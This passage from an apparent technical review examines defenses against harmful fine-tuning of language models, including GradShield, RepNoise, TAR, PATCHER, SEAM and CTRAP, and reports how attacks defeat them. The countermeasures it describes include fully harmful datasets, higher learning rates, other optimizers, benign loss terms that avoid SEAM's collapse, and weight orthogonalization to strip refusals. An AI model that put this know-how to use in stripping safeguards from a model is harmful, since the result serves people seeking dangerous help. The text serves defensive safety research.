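Between p = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the harmful score never exceeded 1.60, and task accuracy stayed between 92 and 94 percent. At p = 1, the harmful score was 1.80, compared with 76.60 for Booster. In all these runs, the provider controlled the training and included the refusal data. An attacker with the weights would leave out both the refusals and the weighting, so the low score at p = 1 is not evidence about open-weight models.

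### Filtering by effect instead of content

A provider can also delete harmful examples before training. Ordinary moderation checks each example's content, so it misses data that looks harmless but weakens the model's refusals. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how training on each example would affect the model.

They start with a simple measure of safety. Given a harmful prompt, the model has a raw score, or logit, for each possible first token of its answer. The measure is

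S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

because refusals commonly begin with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure". For each example x in the upload, they compute the update direction g(x) that training on x would produce, and take its dot product with the gradient of S:

harmfulness(x) = g(x) · ∇S

Training on x moves the weights by −ηg(x), which changes S by about −η times this score. A high score therefore means the example pushes the model away from refusing. Scoring the whole upload takes about as long as one epoch of fine-tuning.

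The provider first fine-tunes the model on the whole dataset and tests the result for safety. If the model passes, the provider accepts it, so an honest customer's upload usually needs no scoring. If it fails, the provider scores the examples and fits one or two bell curves to the scores to estimate where the harmful group begins. It deletes the examples above that threshold, fine-tunes the original model again and repeats the test. It lowers the threshold if the new model is still unsafe and raises it if the model has learned its task poorly. If no threshold works within a set number of rounds, the provider rejects the job.

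Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a mix of 1,000 dialogue summaries and harmful question-answer pairs. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded. They ran a second search only where the rate was still substantial after the first.

| Harmful ratio | No defense | One search | Two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | |
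| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

At p = 0.9, one search barely helped, perhaps because there were so many harmful examples that the first threshold removed too few of them. The second search cut the share of harmful requests the model helped with from 0.95 to 0.25 and hardly changed the quality of the summaries. The model was still unsafe at that rate, and a provider with a strict standard would have to keep searching or reject the job.

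GradShield also worked on examples designed to shift the model's identity, which contain nothing openly harmful. Mixing 100 of these examples into ordinary data raised the average attack success rate to 0.75. Filtering with OpenAI's moderation tool lowered it to 0.29, filtering with Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, lowered it to 0.53, and filtering with GradShield lowered it to 0.01. This supports the view that providers can separate at least some of the data described as "inseparable".

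GradShield relies on an accurate safety test. Hu and colleagues exclude backdoors and enciphered harmful data because a model trained on either could pass an ordinary safety test.

### After fine-tuning: Antidote and Panacea

The provider can also let the customer's job run normally and repair the model afterward. Antidote (2024), by Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, identifies the weights most responsible for harmful answers and prunes them by setting them to zero. Panacea adds a small change to the fine-tuned weights, optimized to restore safety. With these methods, the provider doesn't have to restrict the learning rate or the number of epochs, but the repair must remove the harmful behavior without removing the model's ability to do the customer's task, since both come from the same training run.

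### When every example is harmful

Suppose all ten examples in the earlier batch are harmful and each scores −2. The softmax gives each one a weight of 0.1, the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the weights can show that one example is worse than another but not that all of them are bad.

If the scores differ, the weights can even favor the wrong examples. With nine scores of −2 and one of 0, the highest-scoring example gets a weight of 0.45 and the others get 0.06 each. The harmful answer that the model was least inclined to refuse then influences training the most.

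Antibody needs benign examples in each batch, so it could run into this problem well before p reaches 1. At p = 0.9, a random batch of 16, the size it used for most models, would be entirely harmful about 19 percent of the time. At p = 0.25, the highest ratio tested, this would almost never happen. The Bayesian Data Scheduler avoids the problem at p = 0.9 by comparing examples across the whole upload, which still contains 100 benign examples out of 1,000.

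If the weights on training examples don't have to add up to 1, they could all shrink toward zero. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* tested two weighting schemes without this constraint, and in both the weights of benign examples fell along with those of harmful ones. Lowering the weights on the customer's data could always reduce the loss, so the model learned the task poorly.

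The scheduler's harmful score of 1.80 at p = 1 therefore probably comes from the refusal data, since the weights cannot explain it. In the published formula, the weights on the customer's examples add up to 1 regardless of the upload's size, while each of the 1,000 refusal examples has a weight of 1. Unless the implementation rescales these terms, the refusal data outweighs a wholly harmful upload by about 1,000 to 1. Lisa's refusal phases might help it in a similar way, but its harmful examples keep their full weight during the other phases.

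If every example in a dataset were harmful, a perfect filter would remove them all and leave the original model unchanged. GradShield's bell curves, like a softmax, only compare examples with one another, so the first search would probably delete the worst examples and keep the rest. The safety test provides an absolute standard. The model trained on the remaining examples would fail this test, and the provider would keep lowering the threshold until so few examples were left that the model stayed safe but learned nothing the customer could use. The provider would then reject the job, which is the right outcome for such an upload, though Hu and colleagues did not report a test at p = 1.

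Repairing a model after fine-tuning has little purpose when the dataset is fully malicious. Antidote and Panacea are designed to remove a harmful skill while preserving a benign one, but the model learns no benign skill from such a dataset. The provider can delete the fine-tuned model and keep the original.

### What remains when the weights are released

Someone who downloads a model gets its weights but is under no obligation to use the provider's training procedure.

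| Method | What remains in the released weights |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | The whole defense: refusals trained under disturbed embeddings |
| Booster | The whole defense: weights at which the harmful gradient is small |
| Antibody | The safety training, including the flatness and refusal terms, but not the weighting of examples |
| Lisa | Nothing that restrains later training |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | Nothing that restrains later training |
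| GradShield | Nothing that restrains later training |
| Antidote | The repaired weights, if the provider releases a repaired model, but no repair after the next attack |
| Panacea | The same as for Antidote |

The Bayesian Data Scheduler and GradShield, the two methods that performed well on mostly harmful uploads, do not protect against an attacker who downloads the model.

Antibody is a mixed case, and some of its experiments indicate how much protection the surviving part, the flatness term, gives on its own. With mathematics data at p = 0.2, the full method had a harmful score of 1.24. With only the flatness term, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, the score was 13.02, which was better than the undefended model's 23.94 but worse than Booster's 9.06.

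Adding the refusal term to Booster, again with ordinary fine-tuning, lowered the harmful score from 9.06 to 5.34 for uploads of 1,000 examples but raised it from 44.49 to 48.45 for uploads of 2,500. Each of these tests used 80 percent benign data and a low learning rate, but an attacker with the weights could change both.

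## Defenses designed for released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the only defenses left are those built into the weights. An attacker needs the model to give harmful answers and to keep its general capability. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen such defenses and sorted them by which of these two needs they try to deny. Anchoring defenses aim to keep the model from learning harmful answers. Self-destruction defenses let the model learn them but aim to make that training ruin its general capability.

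The two strategies require different evidence of success. A successful anchoring defense keeps the loss on harmful answers high throughout the attack. With a successful self-destruction defense, that loss may fall as fast as it does in an undefended model, and the only sign that the defense worked is that the model has become bad at everything else.

### Four templates for the training loss

Zloczower and colleagues found that the training objectives of the fifteen defenses reduce to four templates. Each template starts from the ordinary safety training objective, L_align, which combines a loss on refusals with a loss on ordinary tasks. Each then adds or builds in something that represents the future attacker.

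| Template | Loss | What training aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_C(θ) | The model keeps refusing when a limited change δ shifts its weights or activations |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_H(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | Harmful answers are unlikely, and the model's activations hold little information about them |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ) | The model has some chosen property after a simulated attack |
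| Coupling trap | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | Learning harmful answers damages benign abilities |

L_H is the loss on harmful answers, L_C is the loss on ordinary tasks, and α, β and λ are coefficients that the developer chooses. Two defenses from the previous section fit these templates. Vaccine uses the robust basin, with Δ as the set of allowed disturbances to the embeddings. Booster uses look-ahead with a single simulated step, and its penalty R is the drop in harmful loss.

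Look-ahead can be used for anchoring or self-destruction, depending on the penalty R. An anchoring defense makes R large when the attacked model stops refusing, while a self-destruction defense makes R large when the attacked model can still hold an ordinary conversation.

Every template simulates a limited attacker, because the developer has to choose how large Δ is, how long the simulated attack lasts, and which harmful examples to use. Zloczower and colleagues argue that nothing enforces the protection beyond those choices. A defense could still hold there, since a property that training creates near the released weights may extend further, but the loss does not guarantee it, so a developer can only find out by testing.

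### RepNoise: turning harmful activations into noise

When a model reads text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use to predict the next token. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) builds on evidence that ordinary safety training leaves information about harmful answers in these activations and only keeps the model from using it in its output. Fine-tuning then only has to make the model use that information again. The paper's defense, RepNoise, tries to erase the information from the activations.

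The training loss has three parts:

L = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

The first part, ℓ_stability, is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. The last, ℓ_ascent, is the loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises that loss. The noise term is

ℓ_noise = KL( P(Z | X) ‖ N(0, I) )

where X is harmful text, Z is the activations it produces, and N(0, I) is random noise drawn from a standard bell curve. KL is the measure of difference between distributions from the discussion of shallow alignment.

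In an ordinary model, a harmful text about forging prescriptions and another about tax fraud produce recognizably different activations, and later layers use the difference to continue each text sensibly. If the noise term reached zero, the activations for both would look like draws from the same bell curve, and later layers could not distinguish the texts. In practice, Rosati and colleagues replace KL with a measure that compares samples of activations with samples of noise, and apply it layer by layer.

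The ascent term alone could not be relied on to change the activations, because a model can give harmful answers a high loss by changing only how its later layers use them. Rosati and colleagues tested this by training a version without the noise term.

The attacks fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 1,000 or 10,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, all harmful (p = 1), at learning rates from 3×10⁻⁵ to 8×10⁻⁵. A classifier trained on BeaverTails then scored the model's answers, with higher scores for more harmful ones. The table gives the results at the lowest and highest learning rates.

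| Model | Before attack | 1,000 pairs, 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 pairs, 3×10⁻⁵ | 1,000 pairs, 8×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 pairs, 8×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The noise term clearly made the difference. Without it, the defense slowed the weakest attack and had no effect on the strongest.

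The explanation fits the last row less well. A network with random weights has no information about harmful text, yet 10,000 pairs were enough to raise its score above 0.8. Rosati and colleagues point out that such a network just mimics the training data, so its answers were probably useless. But the RepNoise model did not learn even to mimic. If missing information were the whole reason for its resistance, it should have learned about as fast as a network that never had the information. Some of the resistance may therefore come from obstructing the optimizer at these settings, and other settings might avoid the obstruction. Zloczower and colleagues describe independent re-tests that changed such details and overturned some of the original conclusions about RepNoise.

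In a second test, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 351 examples for four epochs to continue text in a highly toxic way. The undefended model's toxicity score rose from 0.24 to as much as 0.74, while the RepNoise model's score stayed at or below 0.07 after an attack.

The RepNoise paper reports that the defense does not degrade general capability and that the defended model can still learn harmless tasks. It also reports that the defense resists kinds of harm not seen in training only if they come from the same distribution as the attack data, which is a serious restriction for a defense of released weights.

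### TAR: training against simulated attacks

RepNoise does not simulate an attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built their defense around such simulations and called it TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It has an inner loop, in which a simulated attacker trains the model, and an outer loop, in which the defender responds:

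1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for several steps.
3. The defender measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become and computes the gradient that would make it safer.
4. In the outer loop, the defender applies that gradient to the original model, together with a second gradient that preserves ordinary abilities.

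Steps 2 to 4 then repeat with new attacks. In symbols, the defender minimizes

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over simulated attacks and L_TR is low when the attacked model is safe. L_retain is the usual loss on ordinary text, plus a penalty for moving the model's activations on that text away from their values at the start of the outer loop.

In step 4, TAR approximates the gradient by treating the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights. An exact gradient would have to account for every step of the inner loop, since the attacked weights depend on the original ones through all of them. Suppose the attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 1.2, and the model would be safer if the attacked weight were a little higher. TAR then raises the original weight slightly above 2.0, which works if the next attack again subtracts about 0.8. That is a reasonable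 assumption for similar attacks, but less so for attacks that use a different optimizer or dataset.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues made one version of TAR to protect refusals and another to restrict knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. For the knowledge version, they first used an L_TR designed to maximize the attacker's loss. The model learned to raise that loss sharply in the first few inner steps, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so an attacker only had to keep fine-tuning.

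Maximizing entropy, which means training the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over the possible next tokens, gave better results. The attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated run. Entropy also has a maximum, whereas training can keep raising an unbounded loss until the model breaks.

For refusals, L_TR is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, which trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that the official recipe uses an inner loop of 64 steps and three simulated attackers, which train only on harmful answers at learning rates of 2×10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁵ and 4×10⁻⁵.

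Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks with different learning rates, schedules, optimizers and batch sizes, some of which used data not used to train the defense. They added several of these attacks because earlier versions of TAR had failed against them. They report that TAR resists attacks of hundreds of steps, and they give 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker's computing power. TamperBench's maximum is 1,024 steps, about twice as many.

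They measured restricted knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to the three kinds of weapon. They measured the loss of general capability by accuracy on the other subjects in MMLU. TAR was far more resistant than twelve other safeguards at a similar level of MMLU accuracy. The other safeguards may also have reduced capability, so this comparison understates how much capability a developer loses by adding any of them.

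### AntiDote and PATCHER: cheaper and longer simulated attacks

TAR simulates new attacks for every update to the model, which makes long attacks expensive. Two later defenses reduce this cost in different ways.

AntiDote (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026), which is unrelated to the pruning method Antidote, trains a model against attacks produced by a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs weights for the first. The hypernetwork takes the model's activations as input and produces a LoRA adapter designed to make the model harmful. Training alternates between making these adapters more damaging and teaching the model to stay safe with one attached. Once trained, the hypernetwork can produce an attack without running dozens of training steps. But its attacks are all low-rank changes, while an attacker with enough memory can change every weight freely.

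*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* makes this criticism of most earlier defenses and proposes PATCHER, which simulates full fine-tuning and reuses the result. It trains a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total displacement of the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps on

L = α L_S(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_S(θ)

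where L_S is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts and α is 0.5. The model thus learns to refuse both with and without the displacement. PATCHER repeats the cycle fifteen times with a new δ each time.

PATCHER's fifteen cycles contain 15,000 defense steps but only 4,500 attack steps. Running a fresh 300-step attack for every defense step would take 4.5 million attack steps. Even with this saving, PATCHER takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

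The argument for long simulated attacks rests on a bound on the error in the defender's gradient. Let T_test be the length of the real attack and T_train the length of the simulated one, with T_train no greater than T_test. For a small learning rate η, the relative error is at most about

η [ M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train) ]

M₋ and M₊ measure how quickly the harmful and safe gradients change as the weights move, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be compared with the safe one. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the second term, but the first term still grows with the length of the real attack, so even a perfect match would not guarantee an accurate gradient against an attacker who trains for a very long time.

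In experiments with Qwen2.5 1.5B, 50 simulated steps gave little protection and 300 gave much more, with smaller gains beyond that. Replacing the displacement δ more often also helped. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 8.8 percent when PATCHER replaced δ every 200 steps and 18.2 percent when it replaced δ every 1,000.

The standard attack in these experiments fine-tuned every weight for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, using 200 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 800 school mathematics problems. This dataset is only partially malicious (p = 0.2), even though the defense is meant for open-weight models. The table compares ordinary safety training with PATCHER on AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. Each cell shows the percentage of answers to which a language-model judge gave the worst possible rating.

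| Model | Defense | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ordinary | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| | PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Ordinary | 56.2 | 39.7 | 67.2 |
| | PATCHER | 33.1 | 20.4 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 90.7 | 48.3 | 91.3 |
| | PATCHER | 56.4 | 26.0 | 55.5 |

PATCHER helped every model, but after the attack Llama 3 8B still fully complied with more than half of the requests in two of the three sets. The choice of harmful data also mattered. When the harmful examples for Qwen2.5 came from Toxic-DPO instead of BeaverTails, PATCHER's rate on AdvBench was 71.4 percent, only slightly better than the 76.1 percent for ordinary safety training.

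The paper also reports that PATCHER became less effective when the attacker raised the learning rate to 5×10⁻⁵. With LoRA at that learning rate, overall attack success was above 60 percent. Switching to RMSProp, an older optimizer, resulted in 44.9 percent attack success.

PATCHER preserved the model's ability to learn mathematics under full fine-tuning, where the model reached 29.6 percent accuracy. With LoRA at the same learning rate, it reached only 16.6 percent at rank 32 and 20.0 percent at rank 128. The suggested reason is that a model trained to be insensitive to changes in its weights may barely respond to the small changes LoRA makes. This failure of trainability matters because LoRA is how many honest users can afford to adapt a model.

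### SEAM: making harmful and benign gradients oppose each other

The defenses so far all try to stop the model from becoming harmful. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that this doesn't solve the basic problem, because following the harmful gradient still leads to a harmful model, even if slowly. Their defense, SEAM, tries to make following that gradient destructive to the model.

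Its central term is the cosine similarity between the gradient g_H on harmful examples and the gradient g_B on benign ones:

L_sd = (g_H · g_B) / (‖g_H‖ ‖g_B‖)

Minimizing this term pushes the two gradients toward opposite directions. When the attacker takes a small step of size η down the harmful gradient, the benign loss changes by approximately

ΔL_B ≈ −η g_H · g_B

If the dot product is negative, this change is positive, so the benign loss rises.

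A model with only two weights shows the effect. Suppose the harmful gradient is (3, 4), and before the defense the benign gradient is (4, −3). Both have length 5, and their dot product is 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0. With η = 0.01, the attacker's step changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). The harmful loss changes by 3×(−0.03) + 4×(−0.04) = −0.25 and the benign loss by 4×(−0.03) + (−3)×(−0.04) = 0, so the attacker lowers the harmful loss without raising the benign loss.

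Suppose SEAM has moved the model to weights where the harmful gradient is still (3, 4) but the benign gradient is (−4, −3). Their dot product is −24 and their cosine is −0.96. If the attacker takes the same step, the harmful loss again falls by 0.25. But the benign loss changes by (−4)×(−0.03) + (−3)×(−0.04) = +0.24, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks almost as fast as it gets better at harmful ones.

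Training for this is awkward because the cosine is computed from gradients, so its own gradient involves second derivatives. SEAM estimates these by computing each gradient at the current weights and again at a point very close to them, then using the difference.

The full loss is

L = L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd

L_ul raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. L_up trains the model to refuse. SEAM has no ordinary loss on benign tasks, although Zloczower and colleagues state that every defense in their survey includes one. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal loss preserved the model's abilities better than an ordinary loss on benign tasks.

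They built the defense with 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. They then attacked Llama 2 7B with 1,000 other BeaverTails examples (p = 1) for 250 steps, at five learning rates. The harmful score here is a classifier's average score, scaled from 0 to 100, and capability is average accuracy on four general benchmarks. The table gives averages over 20 random seeds.

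| Learning rate | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, SEAM | Capability, undefended | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 8×10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

At the lower learning rates, the defended model mostly kept refusing and lost some capability. At the two highest, its capability fell to about the level of random guessing on four-option questions, and its sample answers are strings of disconnected words. The near-zero harmful score at those rates therefore reflects a broken model, which is what the defense is meant to produce.

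The gradient term causes the collapse. When Wang and colleagues cut its weight β from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attack at 10⁻⁴ produced a harmful score of 67.5 with capability still at 47.3. They also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it on 10,000 examples for 50 epochs, but its capability never rose above 25.8.

Before any attack, SEAM slightly reduced the average capability of Llama 2 7B, from 51.6 to 50.8. The reduction was larger for newer models, from 61.5 to 55.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 54.8 to 51.0 for Llama 3.2 3B. The defended Llama 2 model learned harmless tasks about as well as the undefended one. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on school mathematics was 17.3 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for the undefended model.

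### Where SEAM's trap is weaker

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmful score is above 10 and its capability above 30. None of the attacks in their main comparison on Llama 2 7B achieved this. Three of their follow-up runs did, judging by the scores they report:

| Attack | Harmful score | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, learning rate 5×10⁻⁵ | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, learning rate 1×10⁻⁴ | 17.5 | 40.4 |
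| Llama 2 7B, kinds of harm left out of the defense, learning rate 2×10⁻⁵ | 11.7 | 49.7 |

These failures are narrow. The undefended Llama models scored above 77 in the same two attacks, and the undefended Llama 2 7B scored 27.1 on the unfamiliar kinds of harm. But an attacker needs only one successful run, and these failures came from a handful of settings that nobody had tuned to beat the defense.

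Training slowly, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, did not get around the trap on Llama 2 7B. After 12,500 steps, the harmful score was 9.9, just under the threshold, and capability was 39.2. After 50,000 steps, the model had collapsed.

An attacker who notices the collapse might add a benign term to the training objective to protect the model's abilities. In the two-weight example, adding the benign gradient with weight w changes the benign loss by −0.01 × (−24 + 25w) per step. The benign loss stops rising at w = 0.96, where each step still lowers the harmful loss by about 0.02, so the attack works but is roughly thirteen times slower. The attacker would have no such option only if the two gradients were exactly opposite in direction.

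Wang and colleagues tested this countermeasure with weights up to 0.2 and found a harmful score of 9.4 and a capability of 44.6. In the example, a weight of 0.2 would remove only about a fifth of the damage. Real models have billions of weights and gradients that change along the way, so the example cannot predict the outcome of heavier weighting, but the experiment leaves it open. (A separate test with mixed datasets, in which the harmful share was at most 20 percent, also kept the harmful score below 10.)

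SEAM's trap also works only if the attacker trains the model. Weight orthogonalization, which edits the weights directly to remove the internal direction associated with refusal, succeeded on 98 percent of prompts against SEAM and 99 percent against the undefended model. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36 percent. Orthogonalization is not a harmful fine-tuning attack, but anyone who can fine-tune the weights can also orthogonalize them.

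### CTRAP and SDD

CTRAP (2026) and *SDD* also aim for self-destruction, but neither controls the angle between gradients. CTRAP follows the look-ahead template. During safety training it simulates one harmful step, as Booster does, and then trains the resulting model to answer general conversation with a fixed error token:

L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ′)

Here θ′ is the weights after the simulated step, and L_collapse is low when the model at θ′ produces only the error token. Training applies the collapse only at θ′, so the released model should behave normally. For the defense to work, a real attack must bring the weights close enough to θ′, or the collapse must extend well beyond it.

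SDD trains the model on data that pairs harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated answers, so a request for help with fraud might get a paragraph about gardening. An attacker has to undo this training to make the model harmful, and SDD is intended to make that process damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

That link is much less direct than SEAM's. The SDD loss doesn't measure whether harmful training raises the benign loss, and teaching a model to answer the question it was asked could just as plausibly improve its ability to follow instructions. The idea therefore depends heavily on evidence from attacks, and in Zloczower and colleagues' re-tests, both SDD and CTRAP models became more harmful as training continued. Another drawback of SDD is that an honest user whose innocent question is mistaken for a harmful one gets an irrelevant answer instead of a refusal that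 at least explains what happened.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

All of these defenses start with a model that has already learned whatever its pretraining data contained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) instead filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models on what remained. They reported that these models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge.

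That is a very large attack for this literature. A thousand BeaverTails answers at an average of 61 words come to about 61,000 words, so the attack on the filtered models used thousands of times as much text as the one on SEAM. But the attacker in the SEAM experiments wanted a model to use abilities it already had, while the attacker in *Deep Ignorance* had to teach the model abilities it lacked.

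Filtering training data is a durable defense but a narrow one, because it removes knowledge without making the disposition to refuse any harder to train away. A small harmful dataset could not teach a filtered model the missing biology, but it would probably still remove the model's refusals. The model would then also write scam emails on request, and write them well. A convincing scam takes fluent prose, some understanding of people and knowledge of what bank emails look like. Models learn all of these from ordinary text, so no filter could remove them and leave a useful model.

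Filtering therefore suits knowledge that is dangerous, specialized and easy enough to separate from everything else. Knowledge about some biological threats may meet these conditions. Offensive cybersecurity is a harder case, since attackers need much of the same knowledge about software that programmers need to fix it. Even where filtering works, the model can't provide the filtered knowledge to legitimate researchers either, and developers can't apply filtering to a model that has already finished pretraining.

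An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge without fine-tuning the model on it, by putting a document in the prompt or connecting the model to a web browser. Browsing was one of the main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology tests on gpt-oss. A filtered model would, however, have less background for understanding what it read than an ordinary model.

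## Whether robustness to mixed data implies robustness to fully malicious data

The evidence suggests that a defense that holds when 20 percent of the training data is harmful will not reliably hold when all of it is. However, in most of the relevant experiments, the attack also became longer or more intense as the harmful share rose. If robustness did reliably carry over, developers could test defenses on mixed uploads and rely on the results when they release weights.

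### The argument for two requirements

Anyone who holds the weights can move from p = 0.2 to p = 1 with no extra effort. Public datasets such as BeaverTails contain far more harmful examples than an attack needs, and each epoch takes less compute without the benign examples. *Antibody* states the usual assumptions of research on fine-tuning services, that the provider fully controls the fine-tuning and that the dataset is a mixture, but neither has to hold after the weights are released.

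Tests on mixed data also limit how much harmful training the model receives. In Nguyen and colleagues' harshest service test, with p = 0.25, the model trained on 250 harmful examples for 20 epochs, or 5,000 exposures. Someone with the weights could train on 5,000 harmful examples for the same number of epochs, or 100,000 exposures. A low harmful score in the service test may therefore only mean that the attack stopped early.

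Some of the protection in a mixed test may also come from conditions that are absent when p = 1. The clearest case is a defense that needs the provider to weight examples or add refusals during training, since an attacker will do neither. But benign examples may help even when the defense is entirely in the model's weights. Wang and colleagues, who developed SEAM, compared the gradients from 100 harmful and 100 benign batches in one weight matrix of several models. The two groups overlapped in the undefended model and were further apart in the model defended with Booster. They think this explains why Booster still works when a small share of the data is harmful, since the average gradient stays close to the benign one. When every example is harmful, the average gradient is the harmful gradient. Their plot shows only two dimensions of the gradients from one matrix, so it illustrates the explanation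 but does not prove it.

The optimizer gives another reason to expect a difference. Booster and similar defenses shrink the harmful gradient near the released weights. Under plain gradient descent, a gradient one-tenth the size produces a step one-tenth the size. Most of these experiments use AdamW, however, which divides the running average m of each weight's gradient by the square root of the running average v of its square:

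step ≈ −η m / √v

Adam's step is proportional to m/√v, where m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, so shrinking every gradient to a tenth leaves the step the same size. In a mixed dataset, the benign examples keep v large. Suppose that, for one weight, benign gradients have size 1 and varying sign, and a defense has cut the harmful gradient from 1 to 0.1. With one example per step and a harmful fraction of p = 0.2, √v is about 0.9, so harmful examples contribute about 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.02 to the average step, compared with 0.2 without the defense. At p = 1, they contribute 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, the same as without the defense.

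In this example, the same defended weights slow harmful learning about ninefold on mixed data but not at all on purely harmful data. Gradient-shrinking defenses may still help at p = 1, because real gradients are noisy and a defense can change their direction as well as their size. But success at a low harmful ratio does not establish success at p = 1, so a developer needs to test both settings before claiming robustness in both.

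### Two attack strengths in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues ran a weakened attack alongside their full-strength one because several defenses were designed for weaker attackers. The weakened attack was LoRA fine-tuning for at most 64 steps on data that was 2 percent harmful. The full-strength attack used only harmful data and ran for up to 1,024 steps.

They tried to give the defenses a fair chance. For Llama 3 8B, its Instruct version and Qwen3 8B, they searched 40 settings for the most damaging weakened attack on the undefended model. They then searched for the settings of Booster and TAR that best resisted this attack. Finally, they ran both attacks on the defended models, searching again for the best attack settings each time.

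Tuning helped against the weakened attack. With tuned Booster, the StrongREJECT score after the attack was 0.07 for Qwen3 8B and 0.41 for Llama 3 8B, both down from 0.56. With tuned TAR, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.22, down from 0.39. It is unclear from the text whether the 0.56 and 0.39 scores belong to the undefended models or to the defenses with their default settings. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration scored at least 0.82, tuned or not.

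Booster on Qwen3 8B is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a defense which passes a mixed-data test will also resist a fully malicious attack. The experiment does not show how much of the failure was due to the harmful ratio, because the number of steps also differed. With 16 examples per step, 64 steps of mixed data present 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. The longest full-strength run presents 16,384, all harmful. That is about 800 times as many harmful exposures, with a factor of 50 from the ratio and 16 from the number of steps.

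The researchers also tuned the defenses only against the weakened attack. Defenses tuned against the full-strength attack might have resisted it better, though perhaps with a greater loss of general capability. But developers who test only on mixed data would tune their defenses the same way.

TamperBench's implementations of seven defenses also did poorly against its full set of attacks when run with the original papers' settings. With Booster, SDD, CRL or RSN-Tune, average harmfulness scores were within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. Targeted Vaccine and the data-rewriting defense CTRL reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, which is worse than guessing, yet the attacked models still averaged at least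 0.70 for harmfulness.

A faulty implementation could produce failures like these, so Hossain and colleagues checked some of the defenses in milder tests. In one test on Llama 2 7B, Booster reduced the StrongREJECT score after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03, so their version of Booster works under some conditions. They could not confirm that RSN-Tune worked, either with their own code or with the original. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data that CTRL used also ruined the models' MMLU-Pro scores, so the damage was not specific to CTRL's method.

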